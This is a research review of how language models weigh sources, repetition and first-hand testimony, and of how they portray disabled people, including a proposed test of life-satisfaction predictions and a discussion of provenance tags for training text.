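Repetition bias may be weaker in recent models. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on puzzles with an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how closely reports from the same source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from a source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, about 1.7 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and one if they were copies.

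The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. When the errors were unrelated, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 puzzles, and the mean squared error of their probabilities rose by 0.044. The rule itself introduces an error of that size, so their answers must have been almost exact before the instruction was added. Claude Haiku 5.5 became less accurate when the errors were unrelated but more accurate when the reports were copies, which suggests that it had been counting copies more than once.

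These puzzles stated how the reports depended on each other, and web pages don't, so the results are not evidence that the newest models recognise copies unaided. But they show that a blanket instruction to discount repetition can make a model discard evidence. If ten members of a forum describe their own lives with paralysis, a model that counts the forum as one source will lose most of the information they gave.

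### The model's starting view

Models may also be more likely to accept a claim in a prompt if it was common in their training text. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, recorded the probabilities that 12 models gave to possible answers, then added outside evidence for one of the answers. Over more than ten million trials on arithmetic, science and other reasoning tasks, the models adopted a proposed answer more readily if they had already given it a high probability.

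In their account, the model's final log-odds equal its initial log-odds multiplied by a weight, plus the effect of the new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, that weight is 1. On arithmetic questions, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their initial view less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

In the earlier example of 900 outsider texts and 100 insider texts, a model that matched frequencies would start with a probability of 83% that life with quadriplegia is bad. With those weights, the starting view alone would contribute between 58% and 74%, and a document in the prompt would then move the answer. The starting view would weaken the effect of an insider's account, but much less than the imbalance in the training text implies. This estimate assumes that a disputed judgement behaves like an arithmetic problem, which the experiments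 did not test.

Kawada and Kellis also found that successive pieces of evidence together moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition may therefore have diminishing returns, so ten copies may have less than ten times the effect of one.

### Popular and reliable news sites

Schuster and colleagues compared broad kinds of source. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models distinguish between better and worse sources of the same kind. It measures source discernment, the tendency to change an answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.

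The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial, a model answered a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then told it what figure a particular news site gave and asked what it thought now. The site's figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites were real, and the researchers chose equal numbers from each combination of high or low reliability and three levels of popularity. The reliability scores combined several existing sets of ratings.

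The researchers measured source discernment as the rank correlation between how much a model changed and how reliable the site was. A score of 1 would mean that models always changed more for more reliable sites, and 0 would mean no relationship. The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06. When the researchers compared two sites on the same question, the more reliable one produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

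Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03, but both correlations are so weak that neither factor explains much. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a rough substitute for trustworthiness, which would fit the preference for sources with larger circulations in Schuster and colleagues' results.

Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, but its source discernment score was only 0.032. All 13 models now have successors, so these scores may not describe current systems.

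A model might reasonably discount a user's unsupported statement about what a news site said. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by saying that the site's claim had been verified firsthand, or by presenting it as a search result. Source discernment stayed about the same.

The two studies are compatible. Every site in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment would count as a news source in Schuster and colleagues' ranking, so a model could prefer newspapers to individuals and still treat all newspapers alike. Schuster and colleagues also presented rival sources side by side and used facts the models had never seen, while Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one source at a time, after the model had committed to an answer. On this evidence, models respond much more to the type of source than to how often it is right.

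### Judgements that models make but do not apply

Low source discernment could mean that models lack information about which sites are reliable, or that they have it but don't use it. Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by asking the models to rate each site before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some of this information.

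Changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the published scores. Asking for ratings helped, since source discernment is lower without them, but the models still applied their own judgements inconsistently.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap with whole documents. They generated texts about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the anonymous forum 4chan, and labelled each with a matching web address. In one example, an encyclopedia article lists a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story recalls it as $9.5 billion. In every prompt, they told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

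The test has three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document is untrustworthy, and the model should decline to answer. In the second, a good source and a poor source contradict each other. In the third, the model summarizes a good source and a poor source and should leave out claims found only in the poor one. The table gives error rates, shown as ranges where the poor source appeared alongside three different good ones.

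| Model | Repeats 4chan when it is the only source | Fails to give a better source's answer over Reddit's | Uses Reddit in a summary | Uses 4chan in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 26–34% | 60–79% | 20–31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 8–29% | 57–67% | 5–11% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 2–6% | 68–79% | 24–30% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 2–5% | 61–87% | 41–54% |

Models that reason at length before answering did well when two sources contradicted each other. All but Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always repeated a lone untrustworthy source, despite the instruction. Yet when asked directly, every model correctly identified the better sources. Gemini sometimes identified fan fiction as unreliable while planning a summary, then included a detail found only in the fan fiction. These models are now out of date, so current rates may be very different.

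The Reddit results are the most relevant to insider testimony because disabled people discuss their lives on forums like it. Models relied on Reddit more than on the other weak sources, sometimes by a wide margin. The SMeL Test counts this as an error, which is fair when the question is about an agency's budget. But when the question is about living with a spinal cord injury, leaving out the forum might make a summary worse.

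Later studies report the same gap for repeated evidence. A medical trial often produces several papers, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave these papers too much weight as separate evidence, even when they recognised the shared origin. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) also found that models did not always use the cues about a source that they recognised. So a model that can explain why disabled people know their own lives best may still follow a hospital leaflet over their accounts.

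### Where preferences for named sources come from

Real outlets have reputations that fictional ones lack. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied real sources using 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models two versions of a news story, research paper or product offer, with the same meaning but different sources, and asked which was better. The larger models had clear preferences and ranked news outlets similarly.

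In a more realistic test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 news events. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, so the models were responding to the label as well as the article. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

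If these preferences came from simple word association, models would favour outlets whose names often occur near words of praise. Khan and colleagues had asked about "journalistic standards", so they counted how often each outlet's name appeared with that phrase in ten large training datasets. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite a high count, while CNN and the BBC ranked high with lower counts.

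This is evidence against only the crudest frequency explanation. A count of mentions doesn't distinguish a passage accusing an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards from one praising it, so what the training text says about each outlet could still matter. Post-training also matters, since two models that started from the same Llama model but were post-trained differently showed markedly different preferences.

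The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose a paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. This is encouraging for insiders, because a model that can limit a journal's authority to its field might also treat a patient as an authority on one subject and not another. But Khan and colleagues tested only publishers, journals and shops, not individuals.

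### Reliability stated in the prompt

Ashkinaze and colleagues relied on the models' existing knowledge of which news sites were reliable, while other experiments put that information in the prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and Claude 5 (Opus and Sonnet) on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They then added a statement supporting a wrong answer and varied who made it.

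The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when the user proposed it, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy rose. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user. These newer models respond to reliability when a prompt describes it, but Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompts did not describe it.

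Models differed greatly in how often they adopted a suggested answer. When the suggestion was right half the time, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time if it came from the user and 27% if it came from a trustworthy source. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. A model that resists a user's false belief may therefore also resist a correction it should accept, possibly including an insider's correction of a common misconception.

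A model can respond to a source's reliability but do so by the wrong amount. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models a multiple-choice question with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. The professor's hints had the largest effect, and the friend's hints had almost the same effect as the dog's.

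They also stated how often the source was right. Suppose a source picks the correct one of four options with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

A hint from a source that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 7. At 25%, the source is only guessing, so the hint should have no effect. Below 25%, it should make the suggested answer less likely. But the two models in this test, with about 2 billion parameters each, moved towards the suggested answer at 25% and even at 0%. Warnings not to trust a source reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Larger models may do better, but models of this size give some weight to an answer just because it is mentioned, whoever supports it.

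Wording can matter even when the prompt names no source. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same new information after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and measured how far it moved their probabilities. The 15 setups used models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 13 of them, the information moved the probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less when it followed "Someone said that".

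This could put testimony at a small disadvantage. Leaflets tend to state that paralysis lowers quality of life, whereas journalists tend to write that a paralysed woman says she enjoys hers. If models give reported claims less weight, insiders lose some influence merely because of how their views are phrased. However, Jhang's speaker was an anonymous "someone", and models might not give less weight to a speaker with an obvious reason to know.

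### Spiritual and scientific testimony

Few experiments test a speaker whose authority comes from outside science and government. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) does so with claims about the spirit world. It tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on vague, meaningless statements in New Age language, attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had rated the statements 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale when they came from the physicist.

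The models did not show this preference. Guan tested each model both answering as itself and playing a human participant, for a total of 12 combinations. The models judged the spiritual leader more credible in ten of them and showed almost no difference in the other two. When Guan replaced the New Age terms with equally meaningless physics vocabulary, the models favoured the physicist in ten of the 12. They seemed to favour the speaker whose role matched the language of the claim, instead of always favouring the scientist. The test used only two statements of each type, so other wordings might produce different results.

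In another experiment, two inhabitants of a fictional village had been forecasting the river's level. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then supported a natural or a spiritual explanation for events in the village, for example that a fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. In five of the six models, belief in natural explanations was 18 to 30 points higher, out of 100, when the better forecaster supported them than when the worse one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

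Part of the gap arose because the models initially rated spiritual explanations as almost impossible. When Guan described a village where spirits exist, the initial ratings were much higher, and the gap disappeared in one of the five models but remained in the other four. In those four, therefore, a good record on one subject carried over to another only to a limited extent.

A model that matches speakers to subjects might accept a paralysed person's account of daily life but not their opinion of a drug, which would be roughly right. However, the match depended heavily on vocabulary, and the spiritual leader lost credibility when using the language of physics. A paralysed person might likewise lose credibility when discussing quality of life in clinical terms, even though their experience was the same. The experiments did not test either prediction.

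### First-hand experience as a credential

None of these experiments tests whether having lived with a condition makes a source more persuasive. The individual sources have names, academic titles, follower counts or records of accuracy. The disputed claims concern budgets, exam questions and river levels, where personal experience would seldom help.

*LaunderBench* (2026) comes closest in its terms, because it labels evidence as direct observation, testimony (a report from a source that established the fact directly) or hearsay (a report relayed by someone who did not). The prompts tell the model how to treat each type. For example, it may attribute a claim to a first-hand source but must express uncertainty about a relayed claim. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model follows a rule about first-hand reports, not how much weight it would give them without instructions. The label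 also does not separate insiders from outsiders, since a doctor who examined a patient would count as a first-hand source.

A direct test could adapt Schuster and colleagues' method to a fictional illness, which models would not have learned about in pretraining. The same claim could come from a person with the illness, a relative, a doctor or a health ministry, and appear once or several times. Some claims would concern how the illness feels and others what causes it. A model that gave proper weight to first-person authority would favour the patient's claims about how the illness feels, but not about its cause.

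The scoring would also have to change, because the best answer to a disagreement about quality of life may be to report both views and say who holds each. Schuster and colleagues' main test allowed only A or B, and the SMeL Test marks a model wrong if it gives both answers to a contradiction.

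## What models say about disabled people and in their voice

The experiments with invented people and newspapers controlled the text given to a model. The developers of most assistants do not publish their training data, so researchers who study finished models can only prompt them for text about disabled people, or in their voice, and compare it with something else. A model's account of blindness may differ from blind people's own because outsiders wrote most of the text it learned from, because post-training rewarded a pleasant tone, or because the prompt invited a certain kind of answer.

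### Insiders' answers and outsiders' imitations

The most direct comparison comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including impaired vision and ADD or ADHD (attention deficit disorders). For each identity, members answered questions as themselves, and non-members answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four models to answer as a member living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question.

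One question was about the identity itself, for example what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in American society today. Two more were about opinions on political topics, such as immigration, where survey data suggested that the identity made a difference.

The researchers removed words that named the identity, then compared the answers using six measures. For one measure, they represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and found the insider answer and the outsider imitation closest to each model answer. For others, they compared the words used or ratings on a five-point scale. With four models and six measures, there were 24 comparisons for the identity question and 48 for the two political questions combined. The table shows in how many of these the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the insiders' answers.

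| Identity given to the model | Identity question (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| White person | 23 | 15 |

If the models had been equally close to both groups, chance would have produced about one such result in each column. But the six measures use the same answers, so 18 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be. Wang and colleagues do not list people with ADD or ADHD among the groups the models misportrayed, so the finding does not extend to disability in general.

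When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Most people would have given a political opinion, but the model treated the impairment as the subject of the question.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to online text rarely recording its author's identity. When a text does use a label such as "blind person", an outsider may well have written it. This explanation fits the result for White people better than a simple shortage of insider text does. White Americans write a great deal but seldom mention being White, so the label often comes from someone else. In the earlier calculation, a model's prediction depended on who tended to use a given cue, and the same may be true here. People with ADHD may discuss their diagnosis online often enough for the label to lead the model to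 insider text, though the study did not test this.

If labels are the problem, a cue that insiders supply should help. The researchers replaced "Black man" or "White woman" with names typical of each group, such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of insiders but did not fully match them, and Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. The change helped less for White men and women. Names don't indicate blindness or most other disabilities, so this remedy is not available for them.

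Part of the gap in the vision result may come from a vague label, though the totals don't show this. The study's category covered blindness, low vision and colour blindness, and colour blindness is much more common than blindness. If many of the insiders were colour-blind, their answers would differ from those of models and outsiders that both answered as if the person were unable to see.

The comparison also does not show whether a model resembles outsiders because the model's answers are too gloomy, too admiring or too focused on eyesight. Imitations by paid participants differ from the newspaper features and hospital leaflets in a training set, although both depend on imagining another person's life.

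The models also gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. When GPT-4's word choice was made more random, its answers became nonsensical before they became as varied as people's. Even a model whose average answer was right would therefore fail to show the disagreement among insiders.

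These results cover models from the summer of 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two models with 7 billion parameters). Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as developers train models to predict ordinary web text, but nobody appears to have published a replication on current models.

### Cheerful posts and lower scores

The more recent *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) measures the direction of the error. The researchers asked Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to imagine being a person with a disability and to write a social media post introducing themselves. The prompts named autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or "a disability", and asked the models to share experiences, emotions, thoughts or the day's activities, ask a question, or comment on the day's events. Each model wrote 360 posts.

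For comparison, the researchers collected about 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums on the same subjects. They used a model to find first-person posts by people who said they had a disability, and three people then checked the selection. One program classified the tone of each post from its vocabulary, and another screened for signs of depression.

| | Models' posts | Reddit posts by disabled people |
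|---|---|---|
| Positive in tone | 96.4% to 99.7%, depending on the model | About 47% |
| Signs of severe depression | None | 20.4% |
| Signs of moderate depression | 0% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 26.3% |

GPT-4o-mini showed no signs of depression even when playing a person with depression. The models' posts were most distinguished by words such as "share", "community", "unique" and "journey", and the Reddit posts by words such as "job", "pain", "school" and "doctor". The models' stories tended to move from challenge through growth to acceptance, while many Reddit posts described exhaustion or frustration with no resolution.

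The models wrote more cheerfully than these insiders, but they may still have absorbed outsiders' low expectations of disabled people. The study also asked the models to write as "a person", with no disability mentioned, and those posts were almost all positive too. When the prompt mentioned a disability, the posts were slightly less cheerful, with all three models using a smaller share of joyful words and a larger share of sad ones. The generic posts also contained more about careers, adventure and dinner.

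The human posts are a doubtful measure of how happy disabled people are. People often turn to a forum because something has gone wrong, whereas the researchers asked the models to introduce themselves, which most people do cheerfully. The depression forum cannot account for the whole difference, because it supplied about a sixth of the Reddit posts and the depression prompts supplied the same share of the models' posts. But the researchers had no posts by non-disabled Reddit users, so they could not tell how much of the gloom was due to Reddit itself. Asking disabled people directly, as Albrecht and Devlieger did, is a better way to learn how happy they are than reading forum posts or the models' almost uniformly cheerful ones.

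The same mixture of praise and doubt appears in AI-generated fiction. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports on a study of AI-generated stories, which were more likely to present people with intellectual disabilities as a source of inspiration but also often showed hesitation about including them.

Models give a less cheerful picture of disabled people when they answer a questionnaire than when they write a post. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) told four models to act as a person living in the United States and complete a 13-question survey, and repeated this 200 times for each type of person. The last question was about overall satisfaction with life, rated from 0 to 10.

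When the prompt mentioned no disability, the models' averages ranged from 7.4 to 8.06, well above the 5.96 average for real Americans in a YouGov survey. When the prompt specified a disability, the average fell in all four models. Gemma 3's was the lowest, falling from 7.4 to 4.3.

That drop does not isolate the effect the models expect a disability to have on a person's life, because they also tended to make the disabled person older, less educated, poorer and more often divorced, with shorter working hours or no job. Life satisfaction came last on the form. If a model filled it in from top to bottom, it had already described a harder life before choosing a score, and might have chosen a low one for anybody in those circumstances. The researchers did not compare the scores with disabled people's own, so even 4.3 cannot be called too low on this evidence.

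### Portrayals of need

A model can be polite about disabled people and still assume that they depend on others. Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, looked for such assumptions by having GPT-4o-mini play four students who shared a dormitory and had an afternoon to finish a group assignment. In each simulation, one student's list of traits included "autistic", and the other three knew this. Each student had the autistic role in 30 of the 120 simulations. After every conversation, the model answered questions about it from the point of view of each student involved.

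| Question | Answer given by | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Were there difficulties with your partner? | Non-autistic student about a non-autistic partner | 43.2% |
| Were there difficulties with your partner? | Non-autistic student about an autistic partner | 58.2% |
| Were there difficulties because your partner is autistic? | Non-autistic student | 34.9% |
| Were there difficulties because your partner is not autistic? | Autistic student | 75.5% |
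| Did you treat your partner differently because they are autistic? | Non-autistic student | 77.0% |
| Did you treat your partner differently because they are not autistic? | Autistic student | 38.6% |

The model usually portrayed the non-autistic students as adapting and the autistic students as struggling. Its autistic students rated their treatment at 9.21 out of 10, and its explanations often described them as grateful for patience and support. Park and colleagues contrast this with the "double empathy problem", an autistic researcher's term for the idea that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. The model mostly attributed the difficulty to the autistic person.

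The contrast suggests that GPT-4o-mini's portrayal of autism is closer to an outsider's account than to this insider's, but the study had no autistic participants who could confirm this. Most of the questions also named autism as a possible reason for a difference, which encouraged the model to report one. The first two rows of the table avoid this problem because they use the same neutral question. The 15-percentage-point gap between them is the best evidence that the word "autistic" changed the portrayal.

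The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The non-autistic students reported difficulties with autistic partners 58% of the time, but attributed difficulties to autism only 35% of the time. The lower figure is reasonable because the second question is narrower, but it would also fit a model that has learned not to blame a disability openly.

Most people ask an assistant for information rather than giving it a character to play. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on 234 ordinary questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, and on 2,106 variants made by rewriting each question to mention each of nine types of disability. One question was how parents can support children's education at home, and one of its variants was about children with vision impairments.

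The researchers scored tone from the vocabulary of each answer, used a second program to classify how favourable it was, and had another language model judge its accuracy, relevance and completeness. They counted an answer as worse if it scored at least 5% below the answer to the ordinary question.

| Disability mentioned | Worse in tone | Less favourable | Worse in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67.4% | 60.8% | 42.2% |
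| Mobility | 61.6% | 63.4% | 42.1% |
| Speech | 60.1% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Vision | 51.5% | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Mental health and behaviour | 43.7% | 47.3% | 37.2% |

These figures are less alarming than they look. They are shares of question pairs, although Panda and colleagues sometimes describe them as the size of the gap. If mentioning a disability made no difference and scores just varied between answers, nearly half the pairs could still count as worse in tone. The 67% for hearing is well above that, but the 51.5% for vision is barely above it. An accurate answer about hearing loss also has to use words such as "loss" and "impairment", which can make the vocabulary look negative even if the model is not prejudiced.

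The errors in content are clearer. Models recommended captions to blind people and screen readers to deaf people, and one invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. Larger models made fewer factual errors, but their tone was no better. Few disabled people would confuse their own disability with another, but a competent outsider would also avoid that mistake, so it suggests limited knowledge of the subject more than a preference for outsiders' opinions.

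### Pretraining, post-training and the prompt

GPT-4o-mini wrote the cheerful posts, gave the disabled survey respondent a lower score than the generic one, and portrayed the autistic students as struggling. One model can produce all these results because different training stages and prompts affect different parts of an answer.

Post-training is the most likely cause of the cheerful tone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. If raters prefer warm answers to bleak ones, or developers penalise anything that might offend, the model may learn to avoid describing despair even when a character would feel it. Bombieri and colleagues explain the positive tone this way, and suggest that the sadder words in the disability posts come from web text.

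The studies they cite of older and newer models fit their account. In studies of BERT and GPT-2, which predate this kind of post-training, sentences that mentioned disability received more negative or toxic scores. A 2024 study found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more positive about disability than earlier models. But the later models were also larger and learned from different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

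Post-training does less to explain why models treat disabled people differently from others. A general preference for pleasant language would raise the tone of every post, and the generic posts were as positive as the disability ones. Associations learned in pretraining are a plausible cause of the remaining difference. They need not reflect prejudice alone, since disabled people also write about pain, money and inaccessible buildings. A model could have learned to use sadder words both from what disabled people write and from what others write about them.

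Wang and colleagues' comparison offers some evidence against post-training as the main reason that models resemble outsiders. They report the pattern for impaired vision in all four models, including Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had removed moralising answers from its fine-tuning data. Polite evasion is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, this model had still been post-trained to follow instructions, using examples written by another assistant.

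The prompt can matter as much as either stage of training. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that how a model is asked to play a character can substantially change how stereotyped the result is. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* describes research in which models began to give socially desirable answers after a few questions of a personality test. That could help explain why the generic person in Bombieri and Rospocher's survey was so satisfied with life, but not why the disabled person was less so, unless the model treats dissatisfaction as the expected answer from someone disabled.

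A model asked to write as a member of a group may not express a member's perspective. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) used stereotypes that Reddit users had reported about their own groups to study how models write in character. They found that telling a model to write in character had limited influence on how abstract its language was, and they warn that a model can spread stereotypes while seeming to speak for a marginalised group. Readers may be more likely to believe a stereotype presented in the first person.

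To separate the causes, researchers would need to give the same prompts to a pretrained model and to the assistant made from it, and then vary the prompts. None of these portrayal studies did so. Their results support the modest conclusion that models add cheer to most of what they write and that mentioning a disability reduces it. The studies didn't measure how satisfied disabled people are, so they can't show how much of that reduction reflects outsiders' misjudgement.

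### Predictions scored against people's own answers

The closest test against people's real answers concerns health. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. They gave four models a description of each person, including age, education, income, employment, self-rated health and sense of freedom, and asked the models to rate that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They compared each prediction with the person's own answer.

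The models' satisfaction predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. An ordinary regression, fitted to part of the survey and tested on the rest, was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other people's satisfaction scores, while the models had only their general training. More relevant here, people in poor health reported lower satisfaction, but all four models predicted a larger difference than the survey showed.

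Healthy people make this same error when they imagine illness, and here comparing the models' answers with real self-reports shows that the models make it too. But the survey asked people about their health, not about disability, and a wheelchair user may rate their health as good. The models also overstated the harm of unemployment, and three of the four overstated the benefit of education. They may exaggerate the effect of anything people commonly write about as good or bad for a life, including illness.

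A further experiment supports that interpretation. The researchers invented characteristics such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, and gave the models fake research papers linking one to higher life satisfaction and the other to lower. Three of the four models then changed their predictions for related characteristics the papers had not mentioned, in proportion to how similar the wording was. Such a model might apply what it learned from accounts of tragic accidents to the daily life of someone paralysed ten years ago, because descriptions of the two share many words. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), the published version, concludes that models should not replace people's own reports of their well-being.

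A newer model closely matches the general public's view of what makes a good life. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked Americans and GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, working conditions and other details. They collected 31,272 human choices and estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

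This is impressive if the aim is to learn what the public wants. If the skill extends to disability, it could be a problem, because the model would reproduce the public's low expectations of disabled people. Abdel Haq and colleagues did not vary disability in the life stories, so their results do not show whether GPT-5.4 reproduces those expectations.

No published study appears to have asked models to estimate disabled people's life satisfaction and compared the estimates with what those people reported. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, starting from a survey that records both disability and life satisfaction for a representative sample. One possible source is HILDA, the long-running Australian survey that Hashmi and colleagues used and that Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* (2024) describes. It would be best to use answers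 not yet published, since a model could have learned published results. Abdel Haq and colleagues took this precaution by questioning GPT-5.4 before the results of their human survey were available.

The model would receive a description of each respondent and predict their score. The analysis would compare disabled and non-disabled respondents with similar incomes, ages and jobs, so that a model could not lower its prediction by assuming that a respondent was poor. Non-disabled people and doctors would make predictions from the same descriptions, so that the test could show whether the model made the same errors as outsiders.

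The average error would be misleading by itself, because a model may rate disabled and non-disabled people's lives alike too high or too low. A better measure is how far the model misjudges the difference that disability makes:

error in the disability gap = (M_d − M_n) − (S_d − S_n)

A model can seem too positive and too negative about disability at once. Suppose that disabled people report an average of 5.5 and similar non-disabled people 6.0, while the model predicts 6.5 and 8.0. The model overestimates disabled people's average by 1 point. But it also predicts that they score 1.5 points lower than non-disabled people, when the reported difference is only 0.5, so the error in the gap is −1.0.

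The outsiders' predictions help show how large that error is. If they expected disability to cause a 2.5-point drop, their error would be −2.0, and the model would be halfway between the insiders' reports and the outsiders' expectations. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average error across 400 respondents would have a standard error of about 0.1 points, and the difference between two such groups' averages would have a standard error of about 0.14.

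The choice of conditions could help separate the explanations. In the valuation data described earlier, the public overestimated the effects of mobility problems but underestimated those of anxiety and depression. A model that follows outsiders' views should repeat both mistakes, while the other explanations predict errors in a single direction.

| Main influence on the model | Predicted cost of paralysis | Predicted cost of depression |
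|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' expectations | Too large | Too small |
| Extra cheer about any disability | Too small | Too small |
| A general link between disability and sadness | Too large | Too large |

If a model's cheerfulness raised every prediction by the same amount, it would not change the gap or these patterns. Running the test on a pretrained model and on the assistant made from it would show which stage introduced an error. The pretrained model might need sentences to complete instead of instructions, so both models should get the same sentences. The test could also ask about "this person", ask the model to answer as the person, and ask for the average of a group, to show how much the results depend on wording.

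A final condition could tell the model about the disability paradox before it makes predictions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried something similar for sub-Saharan Africa, where the models had overestimated life satisfaction. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku that satisfaction there is typically lower than in most other regions, which corrected part of the error but also changed predictions for countries the sentence did not mention. Likewise, a sentence about contented people with paralysis might improve a model's estimates of their life satisfaction but make its estimates for people with depression too high.

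## Labelling training text with its source

Wang and colleagues suspected that models resemble outsiders partly because web text seldom records who wrote it. Developers could add this information with provenance tags, which are labels giving a training text's source or author. A paralysed man's blog post might begin with "Writer: has the condition discussed", and a hospital leaflet with "Writer: health professional". Researchers have tested labels for websites, countries and topics, but apparently not for first-hand experience, so the case for labelling insiders' writing rests on analogy with those tests.

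### Separate views and the default answer

In the example of 900 outsider texts and 100 insider texts, tagging every text with its source would give the model a perfectly clear cue. A model that matched frequencies would then call life with quadriplegia bad 20% of the time after the insider tag and 90% of the time after the outsider tag. A user could ask for either view, or for both side by side.

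The tags would not determine the answer when a prompt has no tag. Suppose developers tag all the texts but also train on a random sample of them without tags, so that the model can handle ordinary prompts. Outsiders still wrote nine in ten of the untagged texts, so the best prediction still gives "bad" a probability of 83%.

Tagging only one group would change the default, because most of the untagged text would then come from the other group. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. Without labels, the model later answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. The model then reliably answered in French when tested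 without the instruction.

This result may not carry over to opinions, because it involved languages and the label was an instruction instead of the name of a source. Still, it is a reason for caution about tagging only insider text, which could keep the insiders' view available on request but remove it from the answers most people see.

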